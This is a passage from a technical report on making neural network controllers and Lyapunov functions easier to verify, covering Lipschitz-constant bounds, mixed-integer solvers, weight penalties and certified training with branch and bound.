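The violation loss does not measure how easy a network is to bound. To lower the networks' Lipschitz constants, researchers therefore add weight penalties to the loss or build the networks so that the weights cannot exceed certain limits. A proof that uses only samples and a Lipschitz constant shows how much a lower constant could help, and when it does not.

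### Proving the decrease condition from samples

The decrease condition is F(x) ≤ 0, where

F(x) = V(f(x, u(x))) − (1 − κ)V(x).

Suppose F changes by at most K per unit of distance and every state in the region is within a distance τ of a sample. If F is below −Kτ at every sample, it is negative throughout the region.

K depends on the controller. Write L_u, L_f and L_V for the Lipschitz constants of the controller, the physics and V, and move the state by a small distance d:

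- The action changes by at most L_u·d, so the state and action together change by at most (1 + L_u)d.
- The next state changes by at most L_f(1 + L_u)d.
- V at the next state changes by at most L_V·L_f(1 + L_u)d.
- The other term, (1 − κ)V(x), changes by at most (1 − κ)L_V·d.

Adding the last two gives

K ≤ L_V(L_f(1 + L_u) + 1 − κ).

With L_V = L_f = 1 and κ = 0.1, reducing the controller's L_u from 10 to 2 lowers K from 11.9 to 3.9. If F is at most −m at every sample, the samples can be about m/K apart, so their number grows as (K/m)ⁿ for n state variables. The table gives the number of grid points needed to cover the box from −1 to 1 in each variable, with m = 0.1.

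| State variables | L_u = 10 | L_u = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28,561 | 3,136 | 9 |
| 6 | 620 trillion | 780 billion | about 800 |

A computer that evaluated a billion states per second would finish the six-variable proof in 13 minutes for the less sensitive controller and in a week for the more sensitive one.

### Why a less sensitive controller can be harder to verify

This comparison holds the margin m fixed, but a less sensitive controller may also reduce V more slowly. For the system x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u with V(x) = ‖x‖², the controller u = −10x reaches the target in one step, so F is −0.9‖x‖². With u = −2x, each step multiplies the state by 0.8, and F is −0.26‖x‖². Lowering the gain from 10 to 2 cuts K by a factor of 3.1 but cuts the margin by a factor of 3.5. The less sensitive controller therefore needs more samples, about 1.3 times as many with two state variables and twice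 as many with six.

A tighter bound on K makes the low gain compare even less favorably with the high gain. In this system, the action changes the next state by only a tenth of the action's size, so K is at most L_V(1 + 0.1L_u + 0.9), which is 2.9L_V for gain 10 and 2.1L_V for gain 2. The controller with gain 2 then needs about 6 times as many samples as the one with gain 10 with two variables, and about 250 times as many with six.

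Limiting the controller's sensitivity makes the proof easier when the controller reacts more strongly than the task requires. Above gain 10, for example, the controller overshoots the target, so lowering the gain both reduces K and widens the margin. When the controller is not overreacting, the result depends on whether K or the margin falls faster.

The formula for K also overestimates how steep F is. With gain 1 on the two-variable box, F is −0.09‖x‖², whose steepest slope is about 0.25, but the formula gives 8.2. This is because the formula adds the controller's response to the change in the state, as if the controller could push the state in either direction, while this controller always pushes it back towards the target. Using 8.2 instead of 0.25 multiplies the number of samples by about 1,000.

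### The margin near the target

F is zero at the target, so the margin at a distance r from the target cannot exceed Kr. A sample at that distance covers only states less than r away from it. This never includes the target, so no finite set of samples can complete the proof.

Leaving out a small ball around the target makes the proof finite, but it can still require very many samples. For a quadratic V, the margin shrinks with r². With two state variables, cutting the ball's radius from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the size of a uniform grid by 10,000. If the grid is fine only near the target, the factor is about 100. V is also flatter near the target, so if the verifier recomputes K for each small area, each tenfold reduction in the radius adds only about the same number of samples.

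In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) require a fixed decrease, as Wu and colleagues do, which keeps the margin from vanishing. Their systems have random disturbances, and their certificate is a ranking supermartingale, a non-negative function whose expected value falls by at least a fixed ε in one step from every state outside a target set. The target set must have nonzero volume, and the system must not be able to leave it. The expected number of steps to reach the set is at most the function's starting value divided by ε.

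The method of Lechner and colleagues requires Lipschitz dynamics and a Lipschitz controller, but the controller is already trained, and the training loop adjusts only the certificate, adding counterexamples until the verifier accepts it. The verifier must also bound an expected value over the disturbances. Sampling the disturbances would give only a statistical estimate, so Lechner and colleagues developed a way to compute guaranteed bounds on a network's expected output. They used the method to prove stability on two reinforcement-learning tasks with neural controllers, but the results don't show whether training a controller to be less sensitive would shorten the proof.

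### Computing the constant of a network

The simplest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices. The bound holds because a matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never increases distances.

This product differs between the two networks for u = −x from the start of the report, although both have a true Lipschitz constant of 1. The two-unit network has input weights 1 and −1 and output weights −1 and 1, so each layer has norm √2 and the product is 2. If the two extra units of the larger network have input weights of 3 and output weights of 3 and −3, each of its layers has norm √20 and the product is 20. A penalty on the product would steer training towards the smaller network, which also has the tighter interval bounds.

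LipSDP computes a tighter upper bound by treating the layers' weights together in a semidefinite program, which is an optimisation problem over matrices. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) uses LipSDP in joint training, but on a network that models the physics, not on the controller. The controller is u = C·tanh(kx + b), where C is set by the actuator limits and training starts from the LQR gains.

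They fit the physics network to sampled motion and train V on that network. For the proof to cover the real system, V must fall along the network's motion at a rate of at least β, where

β > M(K_f·δ + α + K_φ·δ).

M is the steepest slope of V, and K_f and K_φ are the Lipschitz constants of the real physics and the network. α is the largest fitting error at the samples, and δ is the greatest distance from any state and action to the nearest sample. For a path-following unicycle, the published values are K_f = 45, K_φ = 108, δ = 0.0001, α = 0.007 and M = 4.43. These give M((K_f + K_φ)δ + α) ≈ 0.099, just under the published β of 0.1.

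These constants are hard to obtain. Zhou and colleagues assume that K_f is known, and for the unicycle they compute it from the equations, which the method is supposed not to need. The value of δ is also very small for a space of two state variables and one action. If the actions span the controller's full range of −5 to 5, covering the space that finely takes at least about 5 trillion samples.

Zhou and colleagues add the size of V's gradient to the loss to keep M, and therefore β, small. However, the scale of V is arbitrary. Halving V halves M and β, but it also halves the rate at which V falls, so the condition is as hard to satisfy as before. The penalty helps only if it changes the shape of V so that its steepest slope shrinks relative to the rate at which V falls. The same is true of L_V in the sampling argument.

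### Penalising the weights

Yang and colleagues add c₂‖θ‖₁ to the loss, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the trained parameters and c₂ is a constant. They do not compute the networks' Lipschitz constants, but describe the penalty as an indirect way to reduce them and so make verification easier.

The sum of the absolute values of the weights, ‖θ‖₁, limits the network's Lipschitz constant. A matrix's spectral norm is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and a product of D nonnegative numbers with a fixed total is largest when they are equal. A network with D weight matrices therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most (‖θ‖₁/D)^D. For the two networks above, ‖θ‖₁ is 4 and 16, so the limits are 4 and 64. These are looser than the products, which were 2 and 20, but they rank the networks in the same order.

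The penalty is well suited to removing weights that cancel because its gradient shrinks every weight at the same rate, regardless of size. In the four-unit network, the two extra units shrink together and keep cancelling, so training can remove both without changing the control law or the violation loss.

The penalty is less helpful when it shrinks weights that the controller needs. With a plain hinge loss, it can lower the gain until the condition is about to fail, which is where the proof needed the most pieces in the earlier example with one gain. A weight penalty therefore works better with a safety margin.

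Yang and colleagues also apply the penalty to the matrix R in V. Penalizing R mostly rescales V and ρ together, so the condition stays almost as hard to satisfy.

Yang and colleagues report no run without the penalty. The closest test is by Xiao and colleagues, who trained digit classifiers with a weight penalty and deleted the smallest weights, which left a mixed-integer solver fewer units to handle. For the 2D quadrotor with full state feedback, Shi and colleagues trained on certified bounds, which cut verification time from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and made the verified region 16 times as large, so the penalty had probably left much of the looseness in the bounds.

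### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz limit

A penalty lowers the constant by an amount that is hard to predict. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, instead fix a limit γ for each network before training. Each hidden layer computes Uσ(Wh + b), where h is the layer's input, σ is the activation and b is the bias. U and W have a form that prevents the layer from increasing the distance between two inputs. The researchers compared three such forms:

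- Spectral normalisation leaves out U and divides W by its spectral norm.
- Orthogonal layers also leave out U and restrict W to matrices that do not stretch any vector.
- Sandwich layers build U and W together from a pair of matrices A and B with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I, plus a trainable scaling of each unit.

The network multiplies its input and its output by √γ, so its Lipschitz constant is at most γ for any parameter values. Subtracting the network's output at the target and clipping the controller's output to the actuator limits do not raise this constant.

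The systems run in continuous time under bounded disturbances, which can keep them from settling exactly at the target. The goal is therefore only to guarantee that the state enters a neighbourhood of the target and stays there. The proof leaves out a ball around the target, with a radius between 0.05 and 0.5 depending on the system. Training starts from LQR, as in most of the earlier work. The loss penalizes states where, under the worst disturbance, V does not decrease by a margin that starts large and shrinks during training.

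### Using the limit in the verifier

Wei and colleagues also wrote a branch-and-bound verifier that takes advantage of the known limits. For a condition Φ(x) ≥ 0 and a piece of the box with midpoint m, it can use the simplest lower bound,

Φ(m) − Kζ,

where ζ is the distance from the midpoint to a corner. This is the sampling argument again, with one sample per piece. A better bound uses the slope at the midpoint:

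Φ(m) − |∇Φ(m)|·v − ½Hζ²,

where v lists the half-widths of the piece and H limits the curvature of Φ. Halving the piece halves the error term Kζ but cuts ½Hζ² to a quarter. A third bound also uses the curvature at the midpoint and a limit on the third derivatives. The verifier computes all three where they apply and keeps the tightest.

These bounds need guaranteed limits on the derivatives of V, which the fixed Lipschitz constants provide. The curvature limit grows linearly with the number of layers, and the third-derivative limit grows quadratically. In a test on randomly initialised tanh networks, curvature limits for ordinary networks grew much faster with depth.

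The worst-case number of pieces is proportional to (K/δ)ⁿ with the simplest bound and (H/δ)^(n/2) with the slope, where δ is the required accuracy. On the cartpole, the verifier could not prove the decrease condition in four hours with the simplest bound, but took 13 seconds with all three bounds. An eight-variable robot arm took 9.5 hours with all three bounds and more than 12 hours with the simplest. On the pendulum, the simplest bound was faster, taking 0.17 seconds instead of 0.71, because the problem is easy without the extra derivatives and they take time to compute.

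The controller does not benefit from these improvements. It uses ReLU units, which have no second derivative at their kinks, so the verifier uses only its Lipschitz limit γ_π. The bound on the decrease condition contains the term

‖∇V(m) · ∂f/∂u‖ · γ_π · ζ,

which shrinks only in proportion to the size of the piece. Like the sampling formula, it allows the controller to respond in the worst possible direction. This may be part of the reason why the decrease condition took so much longer to prove than the positivity of V, which does not involve the controller. For the quadrotor the two proofs took 506 seconds and 0.8 seconds, and for the robot arm 9.5 hours and 9 seconds.

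A smaller γ_π would shrink this term directly, but Wei and colleagues did not vary γ_π. They set it to match or slightly exceed the spectral norm of the LQR gains, to give the controller enough authority. The resulting limits range from 3 to 84.

They did vary the limit on V, which they call γ_V. Each time is an average over four random seeds, and every run succeeded.

| System | γ_V | Time to prove the decrease |
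|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 11.1 s |
| Cartpole | 2 | 14.7 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | 17.6 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 0.5 | 293 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 1 | 506 s |
| Robot arm | 0.5 | 5.1 hours |
| Robot arm | 1 | 9.5 hours |

Halving the limit on V cut verification time by just under half on the two largest systems, but Wei and colleagues warn against reading too much into such gains. A much smaller limit flattens V, which shrinks the decrease and the verifier's error together. Because the verifier works to a fixed accuracy of 10⁻⁶, it finishes sooner only because that accuracy is coarser relative to V. A very flat V is also harder to train.

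The verifier's fixed accuracy also affects the guarantee. The verifier reports success if its lower bound reaches zero or if its upper and lower estimates of the minimum differ by no more than 10⁻⁶. For the quadrotor, the required rate of decrease is only 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the target. A run that ended by the second rule would therefore not rule out a tiny increase in V at states whose distance from the target is less than 1.

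### Comparisons with other verifiers and other methods

Wei and colleagues compared their verifier with dReal and alpha-beta-CROWN on the same networks. dReal did not prove the cartpole's decrease condition within four hours. alpha-beta-CROWN took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum, while their verifier took 0.7, and it failed with numerical or internal errors on the decrease condition of the other five systems. These failures may be due to how the continuous-time condition was posed, since alpha-beta-CROWN completed the discrete-time quadrotor proofs of Yang and colleagues.

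The boxes are small, which makes the proof times look better. The quadrotor's box has a volume of about 1.5, compared with about 2,700 for the box of Yang and colleagues. On the cartpole, the verified region has a volume of about 0.5 (5.4% of the box), compared with an average of 306 for Li and colleagues. The problems are not identical, since the physical constants and disturbances differ, but a 13-second proof over such a small region is weak evidence that the method would handle a large one.

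The method used to enforce the limit also affects the size of the region. On the pendulum, the region filled 74% of the box on average with sandwich layers, compared with 61% with orthogonal layers and 60% with spectral normalisation. On the cartpole, all three methods gave between 5.3% and 5.4%. With a four-layer V on the cartpole, however, verification took 41 seconds with spectral normalisation, 59 with orthogonal layers and 78 with sandwich layers, the most flexible form. The paper does not separate the effect of flexibility on verification time from that of differences between the trained controllers.

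### The effect on control performance

Limiting a controller's sensitivity could make it sluggish. Wei and colleagues simulated each system from 200 states on the edge of the verified region, and the table compares their controllers with LQR. Settling time is the time until the state stays within 0.05 of the target, and control effort is the integral of the squared action. The proof times are for a two-layer V.

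| System | State variables | Controller's limit γ_π | Decrease proof | Settling time, LQR / neural | Control effort, LQR / neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 38 | 0.7 s | 11.4 s / 9.7 s | 354 / 256 |
| Unicycle | 2 | 3 | 1.9 s | 4.2 s / 2.5 s | 0.84 / 0.80 |
| Third-order system | 3 | 12.5 | 1.3 s | LQR unstable from 5 of 200 states / 4.6 s | not reported / 12.6 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 84 | 13 s | 5.6 s / 3.3 s | 2.43 / 3.04 |
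| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 24 | 506 s | 4.8 s / 2.0 s | 0.38 / 0.43 |
| Robot arm | 8 | 3 | 9.5 hours | 5.3 s / 5.6 s | 0.13 / 0.10 |

With a limit near the LQR gain, the neural controllers settled faster than LQR on four of the five systems with a full comparison and used less control effort on three. These results do not show how much the limit reduces performance, because LQR has about the same sensitivity. Measuring that would require training a neural controller the same way with a looser limit or none, but Wei and colleagues compare theirs only with LQR and, on the three smallest systems, with controllers trained by the method of *Neural Lyapunov Control*.

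## Reducing the number of undecided ReLU units for mixed-integer solvers

A mixed-integer solver encodes a ReLU network exactly, so it can eventually prove a true condition even with loose bounds. Loose bounds slow it down because they leave more units undecided, and each undecided unit needs a binary variable. Training can reduce the number of undecided units by shaping the weights so that more units have inputs that keep one sign over the whole box, but those units then behave linearly within it.

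### How the solver uses the limits on each unit

The leaky ReLU encoding of Dai and colleagues needs a lower limit lo and an upper limit up on each unit's input. For an ordinary ReLU with input y, output w and binary variable β, the two inequalities that contain these limits are w ≤ up·β and w ≤ y − lo·(1 − β). This is a big-M encoding, in which up and lo act as large constants that switch off one inequality or the other, depending on β.

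Any valid limits give the same final answer, but the solver starts from a relaxed problem. It first lets every β take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program that it can solve quickly. For a given y, the largest output this program allows is up(y − lo)/(up − lo), the same chord that bound propagation uses, so the exact method starts from the same relaxation gap.

If the linear program shows that no state has a positive violation, the proof is finished. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, sets its β to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other, and solves a linear program for each. It drops a branch once that branch's bound is no higher than the largest violation found so far. The largest violation found is never below zero because the violation at the target is zero.

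Tighter bounds on the inputs to ReLU units shrink the gap between each ReLU and the chord above it, so the solver can prune branches earlier. They also determine the sign of more units' inputs, and those units then need no binary variable β.

Interval arithmetic gives limits on a ReLU unit's input with very little computation, two linear programs per unit give tighter ones, and two mixed-integer programs per unit give the tightest. Chen and colleagues point out that the time spent computing limits has to be offset by a shorter main solve. A compromise is to stop the mixed-integer programs early. Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) do this in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* to compute similar constants for another part of their encoding, keeping the best bound reached within a time limit, which is still valid.

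### Counting the variables

Hidden units are not the only source of yes/no variables, since the clamp and V's 1-norms need them too. For the systems of Dai and colleagues, the published layer sizes give these counts:

| System | Controller | Clamp | Physics | V's network, twice | V's 1-norms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 2 | 10 | 32 | 4 | 52 |
| 2D quadrotor | 10 | 4 | 14 | 48 | 12 | 88 |
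| 3D quadrotor | 24 | 8 | 20 | 72 | 24 | 148 |

These are upper limits, for a box so large that every ReLU unit's input can be positive or negative. They assume one action per rotor and a square matrix R in V's 1-norm term. Even the pendulum's 52 variables allow about 4.5 quadrillion combinations, although Dai and colleagues say that the solver visits far fewer in practice.

The 1-norm at the current state needs no binary variables. It enters the violation with a minus sign, so maximising the violation pushes it down to its true value, and the inequalities z ≥ y and z ≥ −y are enough to represent each |y|. This saves 2 binary variables for the pendulum and 12 for the 3D quadrotor.

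The controller accounts for only 8% to 16% of the units in each total. But the totals don't measure how many units are undecided, and in the second copy of V that number depends on the controller.

### How a loose controller adds variables to V

The solver must bound the next state before it can bound the ReLU units that evaluate the Lyapunov function V there. The next-state bounds are computed through the controller, so loose bounds in the controller widen them.

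The two networks for u = −x from the start of the report show the effect when they control the system x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u. On the piece of the box where x lies between 0.5 and 0.6, every unit in both networks keeps one sign, so neither controller needs a yes/no variable. Suppose V is a ReLU network with a kink at every multiple of 0.1.

| | Interval for the action | Interval for the next state | V's kinks inside it |
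|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [−0.6, −0.5] | [0.45, 0.54] | 1 |
| Two-unit controller | [−0.6, −0.5] | [0.44, 0.55] | 1 |
| Four-unit controller | [−1.5, 0.4] | [0.35, 0.64] | 3 |

The four-unit controller triples the number of undecided units in the second copy of V, although the control law and V are the same in both cases. None of the extra variables belongs to the controller, so counting only the controller's undecided units would not reveal the increase.

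Linear programs would recover the true range here, because every unit before V is linear on this piece and the programs account for the large weights cancelling. But this requires two programs for each unit of V, and a method with the solver in its training loop has to repeat them whenever the weights change. With a weight penalty that removes the cancelling units, interval arithmetic gives nearly the same limits.

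The encoding of the system's dynamics can introduce the same looseness. Chen and colleagues study systems that follow different linear rules in different regions, and their encoding needs a bounded set that covers every action the controller might take. They suggest computing this set with interval arithmetic. For the toy controllers over the box [−1, 1], that would make the four-unit network's set ten times as wide as the two-unit network's.

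### What the solvers have taken in practice

Dai and colleagues report times for whole training runs, not single solves, but one comparison gives some evidence about the effect of limits on the units' inputs. Training on a pendulum took a few minutes for a box that reached 0.2π from upright and allowed speeds up to 1, and up to three hours for a box that covered a full turn and speeds up to 5. The networks had the same sizes, so the worst-case count of undecided units did not change, but the second box was 25 times as large and fewer units may have kept one sign over it. The pendulum is also harder to control over the larger box, so the limits do not explain all of the difference.

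Chen and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the number of controller units. Their controllers are fixed ReLU networks that imitate an optimisation-based controller, and V contains no neural network, so almost all the yes/no variables come from the controller. They tried two forms of V. With the quadratic form, the decrease condition covers one step of the system. The piecewise quadratic form also depends on the next state, so its decrease condition covers two steps and contains the controller twice.

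| System | Controller units | Form of V | Copies of the controller | Rounds | Total solver time | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 30 | Quadratic | 1 | 10 | 9.8 s | 1.0 s |
| Double integrator | 30 | Piecewise quadratic | 2 | 5 | 51.4 s | 10.3 s |
| Pendulum beside an elastic wall | 40 | Quadratic | 1 | 10 | 9.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Pendulum beside an elastic wall | 40 | Piecewise quadratic | 2 | 9 | 124.2 s | 13.8 s |

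Doubling the number of controller units made each round take 10 to 14 times as long, far less than the billionfold increase that 30 more variables would cause in the worst case. The second form of V also covered a somewhat larger region and gave the solver a more complicated objective, so the extra units may account for only part of the slowdown.

Schwan and colleagues trained ReLU networks of different sizes to control a power converter with two state variables by imitating model predictive control, which picks each action by optimising over the next several steps. Solving time grew exponentially with the number of hidden layers and the number of units per layer. They recommend depth over width because a deep network can represent more complicated functions with the same number of units. Their timing experiment does not test that advice, because it did not hold the controllers' accuracy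 fixed. Adding layers also tends to loosen the limits computed by interval arithmetic, which can leave more units undecided.

The number of units is only a rough guide to the difficulty. In the same paper, the solver proved that the action of a network with two hidden layers of 50 units never differs from that of a robust predictive controller by more than 0.073. The robust controller tolerates input errors of up to 0.1, so the network inherits its guarantee. Schwan and colleagues trained this network in the standard way. On their larger problems, checking a Lyapunov condition with a quadratic objective was faster than finding the largest error with a linear one, although such quadratic problems are usually harder to solve.

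Solve time adds up when the solver runs inside the training loop. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (Wang, Andersson and Tron, 2024) introduced the method that Abdelgawad and colleagues run after their simulation stage. The method's V needs no positivity proof, so each update solves one program instead of the two in Dai and colleagues' min-max method, and Wang and colleagues report half the training time. The dropped program is the smaller one, with about a third as many variables as the other for the pendulum, so dropping it probably explains little of the gain. Wang and colleagues credit the structure of V, which leaves fewer candidates to search.

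That structure should also make each solve easier. In the first layer of V, all units in a group receive the same weighted sum of the state variables and switch on one after another as it grows. A group of four units therefore has only 5 possible on/off patterns instead of 16, and five such groups have at most 3,125 instead of about a million. The number of binary variables stays the same.

### Penalties for undecided units, and pruning

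Xiao and colleagues, whose digit classifiers appeared at the start of the report, named their paper after the idea of training units to keep one sign, which they call ReLU stability. A unit with limits l and u is undecided exactly when the product lu is negative. A smooth penalty on that product is

−tanh(1 + lu),

summed over the units and added to the loss. It is close to 1 for a unit with wide limits on both sides of zero, and below −0.76 for a unit that keeps one sign.

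| Limits on the unit's input | lu | Penalty | Strength of the gradient in lu |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 3] | 0.3 | −0.86 | 0.26 |
| [−0.1, 3] | −0.3 | −0.60 | 0.63 |
| [−1, 3] | −3 | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| [−10, 30] | −300 | 1.00 | about 0 |

The penalty has the most effect on units that are nearly decided and almost none on a unit whose input bounds are −10 and 30. Early in training, or when the network's bounds are loose, most units may have similarly wide bounds. These bounds then have to be narrowed before the penalty can work, and penalizing the size of the weights does this.

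Deleting small weights also helps, because each deletion narrows the interval bounds in later layers and leaves fewer terms in each linear program. Xiao and colleagues combined deletion with a weight penalty to get the speed-up they measured on digit classifiers.

Removing weights from jointly trained networks changes both the control law and V. This can violate the decrease condition, which may have held only narrowly, so the networks usually need more training before the proof. This side effect matters less for a classifier. The target is still an equilibrium by construction.

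An engineer can prune some ReLU units without changing the network's output over the box. If the upper bound on a unit's input is at most zero there, the engineer can delete the unit, and if the lower bound is at least zero, a linear term can replace it. For the Lyapunov function V, the bounds must also hold at the next states, some of which may lie outside the box.

### Why the transfer from image classifiers is uncertain

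A stability penalty might speed up proofs for jointly trained controllers. The main reason for doubt is the size of the region a proof must cover. A robustness proof for a classifier covers small changes to one image. A unit can keep one sign around each image and still switch sign between images, so each proof is easy even though the network stays nonlinear overall.

When a Lyapunov proof gives the solver the whole box of states at once, a unit that keeps one sign over the box is linear at every state the proof covers. The penalty can then save time only by removing nonlinearity from the networks. Gradient descent can easily do this by raising a unit's bias until its input is always positive, which satisfies the penalty without shrinking any weight.

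If this happens to every hidden unit of the controller, the control law becomes

u(x) = clamp(K(x − x*) + u*),

which is a linear controller with actuator limits. Such a controller isn't necessarily bad, as the mostly linear controllers of *Neural Lyapunov Control* showed. Dai and colleagues think that their neural controller beat LQR on the 2D quadrotor because the network can bend and because it took the thrust limits into account during training. A clamped linear controller trained jointly with V would take those limits into account too. It is therefore the natural baseline for a stability penalty. If the penalised network certifies no larger region than this baseline, its hidden units only add to the size of the encoding.

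V has less room to become linear because it must be positive on every side of the target. In the form that Dai and colleagues use, the 1-norm provides the kinks this requires, so a penalty could still reduce V's network to a linear term. For two state variables, the sublevel sets would then be quadrilaterals with corners on two fixed lines, and the verified region could no longer follow the shape of the true region of attraction.

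This doubt applies less to methods that cut the box into cells and run a mixed-integer program on each, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli do. A unit can then keep one sign within most cells and change sign within only a few, much as it does across images. A penalty computed cell by cell would favor kinks that cross few cells, so the controller could stay nonlinear.

Chen and colleagues leave a small box around the target out of the mixed-integer search. They choose the box so that each ReLU unit in the controller stays either active or inactive throughout it. The system is therefore linear inside the box, and they can check its stability from the eigenvalues of its matrix. For the double integrator, the box extends 0.0172 from the target in each direction, and the eigenvalues have magnitude 0.54, well below the stability limit of 1.

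With a quadratic V, the main proof also covers the small box, because the search includes the box's faces. Inside the box, moving a state straight towards the target scales V and its decrease by the same factor, so a decrease on the faces implies a decrease everywhere inside except at the target. This closes the gap near the target that fixed tolerances and excluded balls leave open. It works only if the controller's linear rule does not change at the target, and a penalty on undecided units in a small region around the target would encourage this.

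### When the number of undecided units still matters

Many recent proofs, including those of Yang and colleagues, split the box of states into smaller pieces instead of splitting on the ReLU units. On a small piece, the input to nearly every unit keeps one sign, even if training did not encourage this. Undecided units then matter only as one source of loose bounds, which a penalty on the bounds themselves addresses more directly.

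Schwan and colleagues point out that the complexity of their method does not depend on the number of state variables, since the solver branches on the units. Splitting the box instead, with each of twelve state variables cut into ten slices, gives 10¹² pieces, about as many as the on/off patterns of 40 undecided units. Splitting the units can therefore be better for a system with many state variables and very small networks. Dai and colleagues split the units in their proof for the 3D quadrotor, which has twelve state variables. For two or three state variables and larger networks, splitting the box is usually better.

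Reducing the number of undecided units helps most in methods that call a mixed-integer solver throughout training, such as those of Wang and colleagues and of Abdelgawad and colleagues, because these units add solver time at every update. In methods that train on counterexamples from gradient search, they add solver time only in the final proof, and only if that proof uses a mixed-integer solver.

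## Training directly on the verifier's bounds

Certified training minimises the upper bound that a verifier computes for the violation over a whole subregion, instead of the violation at individual states. Researchers first used it to train image classifiers whose predictions provably stay the same under small changes to the image. Shi and colleagues applied it to jointly training a controller and a Lyapunov function V in CT-BaB (certified training with branch and bound), which they presented at the Learning for Dynamics and Control conference in June 2026. CT-BaB divides the region of interest into small subregions, trains on the bound for each one and keeps splitting those it cannot yet verify. The first version, in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024), handled only controllers that see the full state.

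### What a loss on bounds rewards

Two networks that compute the same control law have the same violation loss at sampled states, but their losses on the verifier's bounds can differ. The four-unit network for u = −x is an example. It controls x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u, with V(x) = |x|, and its two extra units contribute p·ReLU(x) and −q·ReLU(x) to the action, where p = q = 9 initially.

On the subregion of states from 0.5 to 0.54, V really does fall by at least 0.05 at every state, so the loss at any sample is zero. The interval upper bound on the change in V is

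−0.01 + 0.054p − 0.05q,

which is 0.026 for this network, so the subregion fails. If p and q shrink together, the bound reaches zero at 2.5 and the control law never changes.

Gradient descent instead starts by moving p and q apart, because the bound falls when p falls and also when q rises. If only these two weights can change, a single step that brings the bound to zero leaves p at about 8.74 and q at about 9.24. The weights are as large as before, but the subregion now passes because the gain for positive states has risen from 1 to 1.5, so the controller pushes harder towards the target. The two weights start to shrink together only once the bounds allow the state to overshoot the target, since a harder push then no longer helps.

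Cutting the subregion in half also works. The original network passes on both [0.5, 0.52] and [0.52, 0.54] with p = q = 9, so after the cut the loss is zero and its gradient doesn't change the weights.

A certified loss can reach zero through a better control law, weights that give tighter bounds, or smaller subregions. The first two make the networks easier for any verifier to check, but smaller subregions help only a verifier that starts from the same subregions or finds similar ones itself.

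### Computing a bound that training can differentiate

For a subregion with centre c and half-widths r, CT-BaB first computes interval bounds for the hidden layers, where a layer with weights W turns half-widths r into |W|r. These bounds give lower and upper limits, l and u, on the input to every unit.

The second pass computes linear bounds. It starts from the final expression for the violation and works backwards, using l and u to set the lines that bound each nonlinear operation. At the end, one linear function of the state, a·x + d, lies above the violation everywhere in the subregion. Its largest value there is

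a·c + |a|·r + d,

and this is the certified bound.

The calculation consists of ordinary operations such as multiplications, divisions and absolute values, so backpropagation can differentiate it with respect to the weights. Li and colleagues call this the main practical advantage of bound propagation over solvers like dReal, which return an answer without a gradient.

Part of the gradient reaches the weights through |W|r. This part acts like the weight penalty of Yang and colleagues, except that its strength on each weight depends on how wide the weight's input range is and how much the unit it feeds contributes to the final bound. As the subregions get smaller, r shrinks and this effect weakens.

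Linear bounds for the hidden layers would be tighter, but each layer would need a separate backward pass. Shi and colleagues use interval bounds there because they make training faster and possibly easier to optimise, citing work on image classifiers. The final verifier computes its bounds with the same software library, so training minimises nearly the same quantity that the verifier must later reduce to zero.

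The 2024 experiments use the same network sizes as Yang and colleagues, so network size can't explain any difference in verification time. The controller has three hidden layers of eight ReLU units for the pendulum and path-tracking systems, and one such layer for the 2D quadrotor. The quadrotor's V is quadratic and its controller adds only eight ReLU units and the clamps to the proof, so much of the looseness probably comes from the physics and from V. If so, training can tighten the quadrotor's bounds mainly by changing the control law and the shape of V, and only a little by removing weights that cancel.

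### The loss

The violation g(x) is the one described earlier for the sublevel set S, the smaller of ρ − V(x) and a sum of hinges. Write ḡᵢ for the certified upper bound on g over subregion i, and aᵢ for the worst state that a gradient search finds there. With n subregions, the loss is

(1/n) Σ max(ḡᵢ + ε, 0) + λ · maxᵢ max(g(aᵢ) + ε, 0),

plus the term that enlarges S.

The gradient-search term removes actual violations, which is easier than making their absence provable, so training reaches networks with few counterexamples sooner. It also covers subregions whose bounds are still positive at the end of training. If the search finds no violation in them, a stronger verifier that can split them further may still complete the proof.

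In the 2024 version, the weight λ on the worst state found in a batch was 10⁻⁴. A batch contained 30,000 subregions, so each certified bound had a weight of about 0.00003 in the average. The worst state therefore had about three times the weight of any single subregion.

In each subregion, the search takes ten steps, each a quarter of the subregion's size. Li and colleagues point out that small subregions make this search more effective. In the earlier example, the search stepped over the edge of S, but a search confined to the states from 0.9 to 0.95 would have stayed inside.

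V could be small outside the region of interest, so training might lower the certified violation by sending the system there. CT-BaB therefore treats V as at least ρ + ε at any next state outside the region.

Shi and colleagues trained every network in the 2024 version from random weights, without the LQR start that most counterexample methods use. They present this as a practical advantage but report no run with an LQR start for comparison.

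### Splitting the region during training

A single bound over the whole region of interest would be far too loose to train on, so CT-BaB starts by dividing the region into a uniform grid. Shi and colleagues choose the grid spacing so that the initial subregions fill one or two batches. In each training batch, CT-BaB cuts in half every subregion whose bound is still positive.

To choose which side to cut, CT-BaB tries a cut along each state variable, computes the loss on the two halves, and keeps the cut with the lowest total loss. With six state variables, each subregion that needs a cut requires twelve bound computations, which a graphics processor can run in parallel.

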